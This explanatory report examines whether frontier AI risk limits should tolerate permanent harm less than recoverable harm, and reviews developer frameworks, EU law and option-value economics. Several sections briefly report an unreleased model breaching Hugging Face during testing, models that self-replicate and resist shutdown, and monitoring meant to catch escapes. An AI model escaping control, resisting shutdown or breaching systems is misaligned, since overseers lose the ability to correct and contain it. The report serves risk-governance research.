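# Irreversibility premiums in risk tolerance criteria for frontier AI

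## What is a risk limit for frontier AI, and what would an irreversibility premium add?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write software, answer questions across the sciences and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help criminals break into the computers that run a power grid or help terrorists acquire a biological weapon, and some researchers fear that later systems could escape human control. A small number of companies largely determine how much of this risk the public bears, chiefly by deciding when to train and release models.

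Safety engineers describe a risk by its severity, which is the size of the harm (in deaths or money, say), and its likelihood, which is the probability that the harm occurs. A risk limit combines the two by setting the highest probability of a stated harm that a developer or regulator will accept. It is also called a risk threshold, risk tolerance or acceptance criterion. Older industries use such limits routinely. The US Federal Aviation Administration's figure for a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely is one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator regards the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cited both figures in making an early case for such limits in AI.

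Koessler and colleagues argue that risk limits can put cyberattacks and biological weapons on a single scale, such as expected deaths, so a company can see whether it is allocating its safety effort consistently. They also hope that fixing a limit in advance would make it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide it was fine.

### Why developers mostly use capability thresholds

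At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation. They could define these thresholds by estimated risk, model capabilities, or other factors. Most developers with a published policy chose capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. OpenAI applied one on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards. A model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without a human directing it from one stage to the next. OpenAI's definition of the Critical level does not include the probability that someone will use this ability to cause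 a disaster.

Ease of measurement explains most of the preference. Evaluators can give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds. The probability that its release leads to a catastrophic attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, how competent they are, and how well their targets defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues list further obstacles to estimating that probability. Past incidents are few, so estimators have to rely on modelling and expert judgement. Nobody understands very well why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' own industry body, gives much the same reasoning and contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators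 could work from empirical data and well-understood failures.

Because a capability threshold leaves out likelihood, it can be too strict, for instance where the people who would misuse an ability have no access to the model, or where society has built up its defences. The Forum's brief concedes that such a threshold can also miss dangers that come from how people use a system after release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) objects that a company that never states how much risk it accepts still accepts some, and that its choice of safeguards sets the amount in a form outsiders can hardly dispute.

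Koessler and colleagues wanted developers to use both risk limits and capability thresholds. A developer would first set a risk limit, then build a risk model that maps the steps from an ability to a harm. It would use the model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level would become the capability threshold, which the developer would use for everyday decisions. They did not want the limit to determine decisions automatically, because risk estimates were too unreliable and because a company that needs a low estimate to proceed has a reason to produce one. Crossing the limit might instead require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

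Practice has changed only a little since then. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers still mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk. Quantitative work is under way, and one research group has modelled nine cyberattack risks by breaking each into steps and estimating them separately. But there is no relevant historical data on loss of control to start from. So estimates are improving fastest for harms from which societies usually recover, and there is least evidence about harms that might be permanent. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies and gave none of them as much as 25% for defining a risk tolerance.

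OpenAI's newest proposals follow the same pattern. *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, called for shared industry standards based on capability thresholds. OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which reflects how closely a language model's predictions match real text, alongside other evaluations. The post gives no tolerated probability of harm. Twelve days earlier, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had described a compulsory safety review between stages of development and the introduction of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case could in principle include a risk limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite several proposals under which the developer would have to argue that the probability of catastrophe stays below an agreed level while the system is in use.

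Capability thresholds make it hard to express extra strictness about permanent harm. At the Critical level for cybersecurity, the same ability might lead to a week-long blackout or, conceivably, to damage from which a country never recovers, and one threshold covers both. OpenAI could lower the threshold or require more safeguards above it, but either change would tighten control over the blackout by just as much. A developer could also be stricter about biology than about fraud, but an outsider could not tell whether the reason was permanence, the size of the harm, or a belief that biological attacks are more likely. To tolerate permanent harm less than recoverable harm by a definite amount, a company needs to state how much of each it will tolerate, which a capability threshold does not do. A company could still write the difference into its risk limits and use risk models to set capability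 thresholds from those limits, which is the route Koessler and colleagues laid out.

### The premium and its ratio

Harm is recoverable if the affected people or institutions can regain roughly their former condition within a stated time. Harm that kills people can still be recoverable in this sense if the surviving society recovers. Harm is permanent if no available effort can restore the former condition. Human extinction is the obvious example. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence over its long-term course, both of which leave people alive. The paper treats the onset of a catastrophe and the failure to recover from it as separate claims, each needing its own evidence, and gives no probability for either. A formal model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model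 Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) likewise divides the harm an AI agent might do into reversible and irreversible parts.

Now suppose that assessors judge two harms to be equally large, one recoverable and one permanent. A decision-maker who accepts a lower probability of the permanent one is applying an irreversibility premium. The premium ratio measures its strength:

premium ratio = tolerated probability of the recoverable harm ÷ tolerated probability of an equally large permanent harm

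A ratio of 1 means no premium. At a ratio of 10, a regulator who would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of the recoverable harm would accept only 1 in 100,000 for the permanent one.

Most of the difficulty lies in making sure the harms being compared are "equally large". Permanent harms tend to be enormous, and ordinary risk arithmetic already calls for a lower probability when the harm is bigger. Suppose a permanent harm is ten times the size of a recoverable one. Under a rule that caps expected harm (probability multiplied by size), the probability limit for the permanent harm would be one-tenth of the limit for the recoverable one, with no premium. If the actual limit is one-fiftieth, size accounts for a factor of ten and the premium ratio is 5. The estimate of size must also include everything that follows from permanence, such as the losses of later generations. An assessor who counts only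 the first year's damage and then imposes a tighter limit may only be correcting the undercount.

Dutch nuclear safety rules include a premium for the size of an accident but not for its irreversibility. The tolerated yearly probability is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, and it falls with the square of the death toll. An accident that kills a hundred people therefore has a limit of 1 in 10 million, whereas a rule that capped expected deaths would allow 1 in a million. The extra factor of ten reflects aversion to large accidents. Two accidents with the same death toll have the same limit, even if one region recovers and the other does not.

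Koessler and colleagues come closer by advising a wider safety margin for harms that are more severe and harder to reverse, for example a wider margin for fatalities than for injuries. Death is both worse and more final than most injuries, so this example does not show how much of the margin is due to irreversibility, and they suggest no figure.

A low limit for permanent harm doesn't prove that there is a premium, because a limit that covers fewer scenarios should be lower anyway. US launch regulators replaced three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which was about as strict. Similarly, if a regulator splits an overall limit of 1 in 10,000 equally between recoverable and permanent harm, each gets a lower limit of 5 in 100,000, but the premium ratio is 1.

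A rule can contain the premium in any of three forms.

| Form | What the release must satisfy | Premium ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | Probability of recoverable harm no higher than A; probability of permanent harm no higher than a smaller number B | A ÷ B |
| Weight | Probability of recoverable harm, plus w times the probability of permanent harm, no higher than a single limit | w |
| Prohibition | No probability of the permanent harm is acceptable | Infinite |

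With separate limits, the rule-maker sets the ratio directly. With a weight, w, the ratio equals w. A release that threatens only recoverable harm passes if the probability of that harm is at most the single limit, L. A release that threatens only permanent harm passes if w times the probability of that harm is at most L, so that probability can be at most L ÷ w. A prohibition sets the tolerated probability of permanent harm at zero, and the ratio grows without bound as that probability approaches zero.

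Separate limits and a weighted sum can give different results for the same release even when they use the same ratio, because separate limits test each probability alone and a weighted sum combines them. Ziosi and colleagues describe the weighted sum as one of the simpler established ways to combine different risks. They add that few researchers have examined whether such methods suit frontier AI, and that developers tend to assess risks one at a time in their frameworks.

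### An invented case

The arithmetic is easier to follow with a fixed example. This one is fictional, and its numbers are illustrative, not estimates or figures from any developer.

Suppose a company wants to release a model for one year. Its assessors estimate that, compared with not releasing it, the release would raise the chance of a recoverable disaster by 4 in 100,000 and the chance of a permanent one by 1 in 100,000. They judge the two disasters equally large, even after counting the permanent one's lasting losses. The estimates include any disaster that the year's use sets in motion, even if the damage comes later, because a strict twelve-month window would leave out, for example, a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

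The company's ordinary limit on the sum of the two probabilities is 1 in 10,000, or 10 in 100,000. The sum is 5 in 100,000, half the limit, so the release passes. The company can add the probabilities because the disasters are the same size and a single disaster cannot be both recoverable and permanent. If the sizes differed, it would have to add expected harms instead. The same numbers also describe a 5 in 100,000 chance of some disaster and a 1 in 5 chance, called the non-recovery probability, that the disaster proves permanent once it has begun.

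A limit of 1 in 10,000 is loose by the standards of other industries. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, and a permanent disaster would presumably be far worse than such an accident. This section uses 1 in 10,000 to keep the arithmetic simple.

Under the ordinary limit, the mix of outcomes makes no difference. The release would have passed by the same margin if the assessors had found a 1 in 100,000 chance of the recoverable disaster and a 4 in 100,000 chance of the permanent one, or if the entire 5 in 100,000 chance had been of permanent disaster. With a premium ratio above 1, the company could no longer treat these three cases as equally acceptable.

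## What do current AI safety frameworks and laws say about irreversible harm?

None of the company frameworks and laws discussed here contains an irreversibility premium, meaning a lower tolerated probability for a harm because it is permanent. Most of the companies and legislatures have never stated a tolerated probability. OpenAI and the European Commission do use irreversibility to choose which risks to study, Google DeepMind uses something close to it to justify tighter security, and EU law uses it to define an event that companies must report.

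### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's main safety policy, deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability closely, testing for it at each covered release and preparing safeguards in advance, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

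- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to a severe harm.
- Measurable: evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible scenario in the area would reach the size set out above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
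- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

Three areas currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research.

The word "or" makes the last criterion much broader than a test for permanent harm. Immediate harm meets it regardless of the prospects of recovery, so a cyberattack that cuts a country's power for a week qualifies even if engineers then restore every substation. A slow harm that nobody can stop also meets it. The criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and fixable, such as a gradual rise in a type of fraud that banks could learn to block.

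OpenAI's criterion treats an outcome as "irremediable" if, once it has occurred, the severe harm can no longer be averted or remedied. Such harm need not be permanent in the sense used in the previous section. If terrorists released a pathogen for which there is no treatment, thousands of deaths might be unavoidable, which would make the outcome irremediable under OpenAI's criterion. The harm would still be recoverable if the surviving society regained roughly its former condition within a decade.

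The criterion also has no role in deciding how much risk OpenAI accepts from an ability it tracks. It only helps decide which areas to track, and its influence there is limited because a risk must meet all five criteria. A permanent harm that evaluators cannot yet measure does not qualify.

Some frameworks have less definite rules for some of the harms most likely to be permanent than for harms that are easier to measure. One example is "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, which is one of the more obvious routes to a lasting loss of human control. OpenAI made this a research category, for which it develops threat models and tests but has not yet set High and Critical thresholds. It said the threat models were not mature enough. Cohere, a Canadian developer, went further and excluded autonomy and self-replication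 from its framework because the research was too immature, according to Stelling and colleagues. Both decisions are understandable, since a company cannot set a threshold for something it cannot test.

The same 2025 revision removed persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs, from the framework. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi was entirely unpersuaded by the argument that persuasion did not fit the criteria, and reported that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, had recommended restoring it as at least a research category. OpenAI has not explained which criterion persuasion failed. If it failed the last one, the company must have judged the harm both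 slow and remediable, and it is debatable whether a lasting change in how a society governs itself is remediable.

### Whether "irremediable" risks get stricter treatment

OpenAI describes one tracked risk, AI self-improvement, as potentially irremediable. In its notes on the 2025 changes, it says it gave self-improvement its own category partly for that reason, because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could be hard to track and have severe consequences that are hard to predict. If irreversibility raised OpenAI's standards, the safeguards for self-improvement ought to be stricter than those for biology or cybersecurity.

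OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not set stricter requirements for self-improvement, the category it calls potentially irremediable. At the High threshold, a model with dangerous biological abilities needs strong security controls and safeguards against misuse before outside release. A model with dangerous cyber abilities needs both of those, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A model at the High level for self-improvement needs only the security controls. This is understandable, because OpenAI treats that level as an early warning. It corresponds to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, which is not dangerous in itself. At the Critical threshold, however, all three categories have the same central requirement, which is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified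 adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's framework separates High from Critical by novelty. A High ability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. A new method of cyberattack could therefore count as Critical even if its victims could restore everything from backups, and an ability that made a familiar route to permanent harm much easier could remain at High. In practice, novelty and irreversibility may often overlap, since people are unprepared for an unprecedented attack and so recover from it less easily. The biological Critical level reflects this overlap, with OpenAI warning of millions of deaths "with few available societal safeguards", but the framework doesn't make that a condition of reaching the level.

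The remaining place for a premium would be the risk that OpenAI accepts after applying its safeguards. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but specifies no probability. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticised the sections on safeguards for giving no level of assurance and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's summary of this clause makes no exception for irreversible harm.

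The first version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), explicitly included existential risk in its definition of catastrophic risk. The 2025 definition of severe harm uses only the thresholds for deaths, injuries and financial losses. Extinction exceeds those thresholds, so the framework still covers it. But the definition no longer shows that OpenAI has permanent disaster in mind, and it puts an event that kills five thousand people in the same class as one that kills everybody.

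### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company's models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in the framework, which mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, pointed to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and to the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an unreleased OpenAI model during testing.

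OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November 2026. When it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it linked to Version 2, from April 2025. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices and described safety cases as something to build towards. It was still applying the Critical rating on 5 November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Version 2 is therefore the best available guide to OpenAI's commitments.

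OpenAI's changes since August are relevant to whether a harm can be undone, though they don't include a risk limit. Monitoring software now examines every token, or small piece of text, that its most capable models process in training, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this uses about 20% extra computing. No such monitoring was running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Catching an escape within half an hour should make it easier to contain and so less likely to become permanent. That is a reason to expect less permanent harm from a given release, but OpenAI would still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

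OpenAI's strongest statement about permanent harm came on 30 November, when chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Taken literally, the statement compares never having superintelligence with definitely losing control. In practice, a developer has to decide whether to build a system that will probably stay under control but has some small chance of not doing so. Someone who agreed entirely with Altman and Brockman might accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing control or refuse a 1 in a million chance.

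### Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework as a partial source for its five criteria, and Meta also uses the "instantaneous or irremediable" test. Meta applies the test to outcomes and lists the catastrophic ones it intends to prevent. These include widespread economic damage to individuals or companies through large-scale fraud, and an automated attack that compromises a well-defended corporate network from end to end. Both could be disastrous for the victims, but an economy would normally recover from either. Their inclusion confirms that recoverable harm can meet the test.

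Meta's list is more specific than most, but it does not state how likely each outcome is allowed to be. Meta promises to reduce risk to "moderate levels", a phrase Stelling and colleagues criticise as undefined. Meta has therefore named outcomes that could each have a separate probability limit, but has not set any limits.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, defined catastrophic risk by its scale, as devastation such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. Version 2.2, from May 2025, included a rough verbal probability. For models that needed its third level of safeguards, it had to be "highly unlikely" that people trying to misuse a widely available system could consistently obtain information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophic harm. This is closer to a risk limit than OpenAI's "sufficiently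 minimize" because it addresses likelihood. But it applies to extracting information, several steps before any disaster, and is no stricter where the disaster would be permanent. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3 in February 2026.

Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", its version of capability thresholds, at points where it sees a heightened risk of severe harm, a term it does not define. It also sets levels for misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company called these levels exploratory and expressly declined to attach any criterion for accepting risk. xAI stated a tolerance for misuse, set at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but none for loss of control. Both frameworks lack a stated criterion for the harm most likely to be permanent, though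 neither company was claiming that loss of control matters less.

Among the company frameworks, DeepMind's security rules come closest to an irreversibility premium. DeepMind recommends substantially stronger security for models that could speed up AI research, arguing that thieves could use them to develop still more powerful models. That might damage society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI, with effects that "may have long-lasting consequences". Persistence is therefore part of the reason for the stricter safeguard, but DeepMind combines it with the size of the damage, so it is unclear how much extra security it would recommend if the same damage were temporary. The rules also do not specify an acceptable probability of theft.

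### European law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of that code, covers large-scale dangers, which the Act calls systemic risks. An appendix lists characteristics that help developers judge whether a risk is systemic, including whether the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse and how quickly it would unfold.

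The Commission uses irreversibility to help identify systemic risks, much as OpenAI uses the last of its criteria to decide which risks to track. But the Commission lists irreversibility separately from speed, so a harm that is only fast doesn't count as irreversible. Irreversibility can count towards treating a risk as systemic, but neither it nor speed is required. It has no further role once the developer has put the risk on its list.

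The Code is stricter than most company frameworks about how developers decide which risks are acceptable. A signatory must describe and justify its criteria for accepting a systemic risk, including its risk tiers, and outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. A company could comply by setting a lower limit for permanent harm than for recoverable harm and explaining why, but it could also comply with tiers that ignore permanence. The Commission leaves this choice to the developer, and the Code sets no probability threshold.

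The Code gives some indication of how its drafters expected permanence to count. Where the appendix is unclear, signatories are to interpret it in light of the Act's definitions of systemic risk and risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Since this definition doesn't mention permanence separately, a developer would naturally treat it as part of severity. That would often produce a stricter limit for permanent harm, because losses that last longer are larger. It would not add a premium for irreversibility, because the severity estimate would already include the lasting losses.

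The Code's version of the precautionary principle does not distinguish temporary from permanent harm either. Signatories recognise the principle as especially important where missing or poor-quality scientific data prevents a full assessment. The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a standard statement of the principle, applied it to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Irreversibility was therefore enough to bring a threat within its scope but, as in OpenAI's criterion, was one of two alternatives.

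The AI Act itself has the opposite construction. Its definition of "serious incident" includes "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", so a disruption must be both serious and irreversible to qualify under this heading. Read literally, this excludes a nationwide blackout that ended after a week. The blackout could still be a serious incident if somebody died or if it seriously damaged property or the environment, because the Act lists those outcomes separately and doesn't require them to be irreversible.

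The definition determines what a company must tell the authorities after something has gone wrong, but does not affect how much risk the company could take beforehand. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk AI system has at most 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 days if somebody has died, but only two days to report an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Permanence may not be the whole reason for the shorter deadline, because the same deadline applies to widespread infringements of the law, and infrastructure failures are urgent in any case. Under the Act, the Commission also considers reversibility when deciding whether to add uses to the list of high-risk systems, with a presumption that harm to health, safety or fundamental rights is not easily reversible.

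### California's definition and OpenAI's compliance document

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the California law and the EU Code, uses nearly the same figures but leaves out serious injuries.

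These thresholds are far lower than the thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. They bring many more scenarios under the rules, and a country could recover from most of the additional ones, such as an accident that kills sixty people. The definition also does not distinguish among harms above the thresholds. A chemical attack that kills sixty people and a pandemic that ends civilisation are both catastrophic risks, and California requires the same kind of document for each.

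California's definition may not cover some permanent harms. If AI systems gradually took over decisions about the economy and public life until people could no longer take them back, and nobody died and no property was damaged along the way, humanity would have lost control of its future without an incident that reached either of California's figures. OpenAI's document is broader because it uses the figures as examples of severe harm and has a separate category for loss of control. It defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which covers both a model that escapes its operator for an hour and one that nobody ever recaptures.

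The document also contains OpenAI's most explicit account of how it accepts risk. The company estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It considers the scale and probability of harm when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it adds "appropriate safety margins". As one such margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

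This could accommodate a premium fairly easily, since OpenAI would only have to widen the margin when the harm might be permanent. OpenAI may already do this informally. But its published example concerns uncertainty about what a model can do, and it gives neither a probability nor a rule for how wide the margin should be, so an outsider couldn't check whether permanence had any effect.

This matters more in California because the state can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks. If a company published a lower risk limit for permanent harm, it would give the state something to enforce, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. An explicit premium therefore has more legal weight, but cautious companies also have a legal reason to avoid writing one.

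### How companies scored on stating a risk tolerance

Stelling and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on whether companies have said how much risk they accept. They work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and they scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One researcher scored the criteria on risk governance, another scored the rest, and two more checked the scores for consistency across companies. A score of 0% meant the framework did not mention the practice, 50% meant a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% meant an exemplary one.

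Almost all the companies scored below 10% on setting a risk tolerance. The exceptions were Meta at 22%, OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Companies did better on one criterion within that score, describing unacceptable outcomes in words. Eight of the twelve scored at least 25% on it, and Meta scored 75% for its list of outcomes. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI had the highest score on that criterion, 10%, because it put figures on severe harm, but it did not say what probability of that harm would be acceptable. Almost all scores were zero for consulting outsiders or the public about the tolerance and for justifying departures from industry norms.

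The exact percentages deserve some caution because the scoring involved judgement, as the researchers acknowledge, and used a deliberately demanding benchmark. The researchers also scored only published frameworks, so a company with a strict internal limit would still have scored badly. SaferAI had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework, but G42 was not among the three that did best on risk tolerance. The main finding still holds, since anyone can read the frameworks and see that the probabilities are missing.

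Without those probabilities a reader cannot calculate a premium ratio, however strict a company may be about permanent harm in practice.

The study did not test for a premium. Under the criterion on describing tolerance in words, a framework must state the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, but the amounts "need not differ" between areas. A company that accepted the same probability of a crippling cyberattack and of permanent loss of control could receive full marks. Elsewhere, Stelling and colleagues argue that irreversible harm removes the chance to learn from accidents, which is how aviation and other industries improved, so companies should identify risks and plan safeguards earlier. Like OpenAI and the Commission, they use irreversibility as a reason to pay attention to a risk, but not to set a stricter limit on it.

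NVIDIA calculates risk as likelihood times severity times observability. The formula has no factor for permanence, but one could be added, and it would work like the weight described in the previous section. Stelling and colleagues found that the formula did not seem connected to any specific scenario.

The figures in these texts measure the size of a harm, a model's capability or the time allowed for a report. None is a ratio between tolerated probabilities or a weight on permanent harm.

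| Text | Wording that bears on irreversibility | Function |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | "Instantaneous or irremediable" | One of five tests for deciding which abilities to track |
| The same, notes on changes | Self-improvement risk is "potentially irremediable" | Explains why self-improvement has its own category |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | "Instantaneous or irremediable" | Selects the outcomes Meta aims to prevent |
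| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (2025, since replaced) | None in its release standard, under which attackers must be "highly unlikely" to get substantial help | Sets the strength of safeguards, whether or not the harm is permanent |
| Google DeepMind's safety framework | Theft of a model may have "long-lasting consequences" | Part of the reason for stronger security |
| European Commission, Safety and Security Chapter | Harm difficult or impossible to reverse | Helps developers identify systemic risks |
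| EU AI Act, definition of a serious incident | "Serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure | Triggers a report after the event, with a two-day deadline for high-risk systems |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | None; more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Defines the risks a developer's framework must cover |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | None in its definition of severe harm; more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Defines the risks OpenAI assesses to comply with the law |

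## Why tolerate a permanent harm less than an equally large recoverable one?

If permanence mattered only because it makes a harm bigger, counting all the damage would be enough, and company frameworks and laws would not need a premium. A premium needs a separate reason, and there are two serious candidates. The first is that someone who takes an irreversible step can no longer act on what they learn afterwards. The second is that a society that suffers a permanent disaster cannot use the experience to correct the limit that allowed it.

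### Lasting longer makes a harm larger

Suppose an AI-assisted attack costs a country $1 billion a year until it recovers. Economists usually discount later losses, counting them for less by a fixed percentage a year. At 4%, ten years of these losses total about $8 billion in today's terms and permanent losses total $25 billion, so permanence roughly triples the harm. At 1%, the totals are about $9.5 billion and $100 billion, so permanence multiplies the harm by more than ten.

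People can reasonably disagree about the discount rate, which makes a large difference to how strict a limit should be. But choosing a different rate changes the size assigned to a harm, so the premium ratio would still be 1.

In *Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2010) points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. He separates two things people may mean by the word, which are the value of staying flexible when the future is uncertain and the loss of something distinctive or even unique, such as a species. Uniqueness also affects the size of a harm, since an assessor who prices a species at the cost of a replacement will price it too low. If a loss has no price at all, nobody can call it "equally large" to another loss or calculate a premium ratio between them. Flexibility is the more promising basis for a premium.

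### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists call the value of being able to act on later information quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) introduced the idea for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Someone who waits can still decide whether to build after learning more about what the wilderness is worth, but someone who has already built can't use that information. Arrow and Fisher derived the result for a risk-neutral decision-maker, so it doesn't depend on risk aversion.

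The OECD, which publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The concept applies only when there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible and there is a real opportunity to learn more.

In a hypothetical example with two periods, deploying an AI system earns 10 in each period, but there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous and causes a permanent loss of 150. A developer that waits one period learns whether the system is dangerous and deploys only if it is safe.

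| Choice | Calculation | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now; the loss is permanent | 10 + 10 − (10% × 150) | 5 |
| Wait one period, then deploy only if safe | 90% × 10 | 9 |
| Deploy now; withdraw the system after a loss of only 15 | 10 + (90% × 10) − (10% × 15) | 17.5 |

A developer choosing only between deploying now and never deploying will deploy, because 5 is better than nothing, but one that also considers waiting will wait, because waiting is worth 9. The quasi-option value is the value of waiting when information arrives minus the value of waiting when none does. Without information, deploying in the second period would earn 10 and lose 15 on average, so the developer would never deploy and waiting would be worth 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 9. Subtracting it from the 5 for immediate deployment gives −4, which leads to the same decision as comparing 5 with 9.

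If the developer can withdraw the system after losing only 15, immediate deployment is the best choice by a wide margin. Withdrawal avoids 135 of the loss in the dangerous case, which raises expected value by 13.5. It also gives up the second period's earnings in that case, which lowers expected value by 1. The net gain of 12.5 raises the expected value of immediate deployment from 5 to 17.5.

Releases are rarely all or nothing, because a developer can start with a few customers and add more. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of his conclusions about this kind of option value change when a decision-maker can choose any level of development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from Resources for the Future, concludes that irreversibility justifies caution in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but not when people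 are very unwilling to move consumption from one period to another.

### Does waiting teach anything?

The example generously assumes that the developer learns the truth with certainty in one period, at no cost and without anyone using the system.

Suppose instead that testing detects a dangerous system only half the time and never flags a safe one as dangerous. Waiting is then worth only 2, compared with 5 for deploying now, because the developer will still deploy the dangerous systems that the tests miss. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the tests catch more than about 71% of dangerous systems.

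Arrow and Fisher made the same kind of assumption. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called it "independent learning", meaning that information about the consequences of development arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. The assumption is fairly natural for a wilderness, which biologists can study without anybody building on it, but it is the main point in dispute for AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, keep the assumption. In their model each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors can go back to the old technology and others are stuck with the new one and its damage. A planner who cares only about expected output should switch a sector when

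yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck

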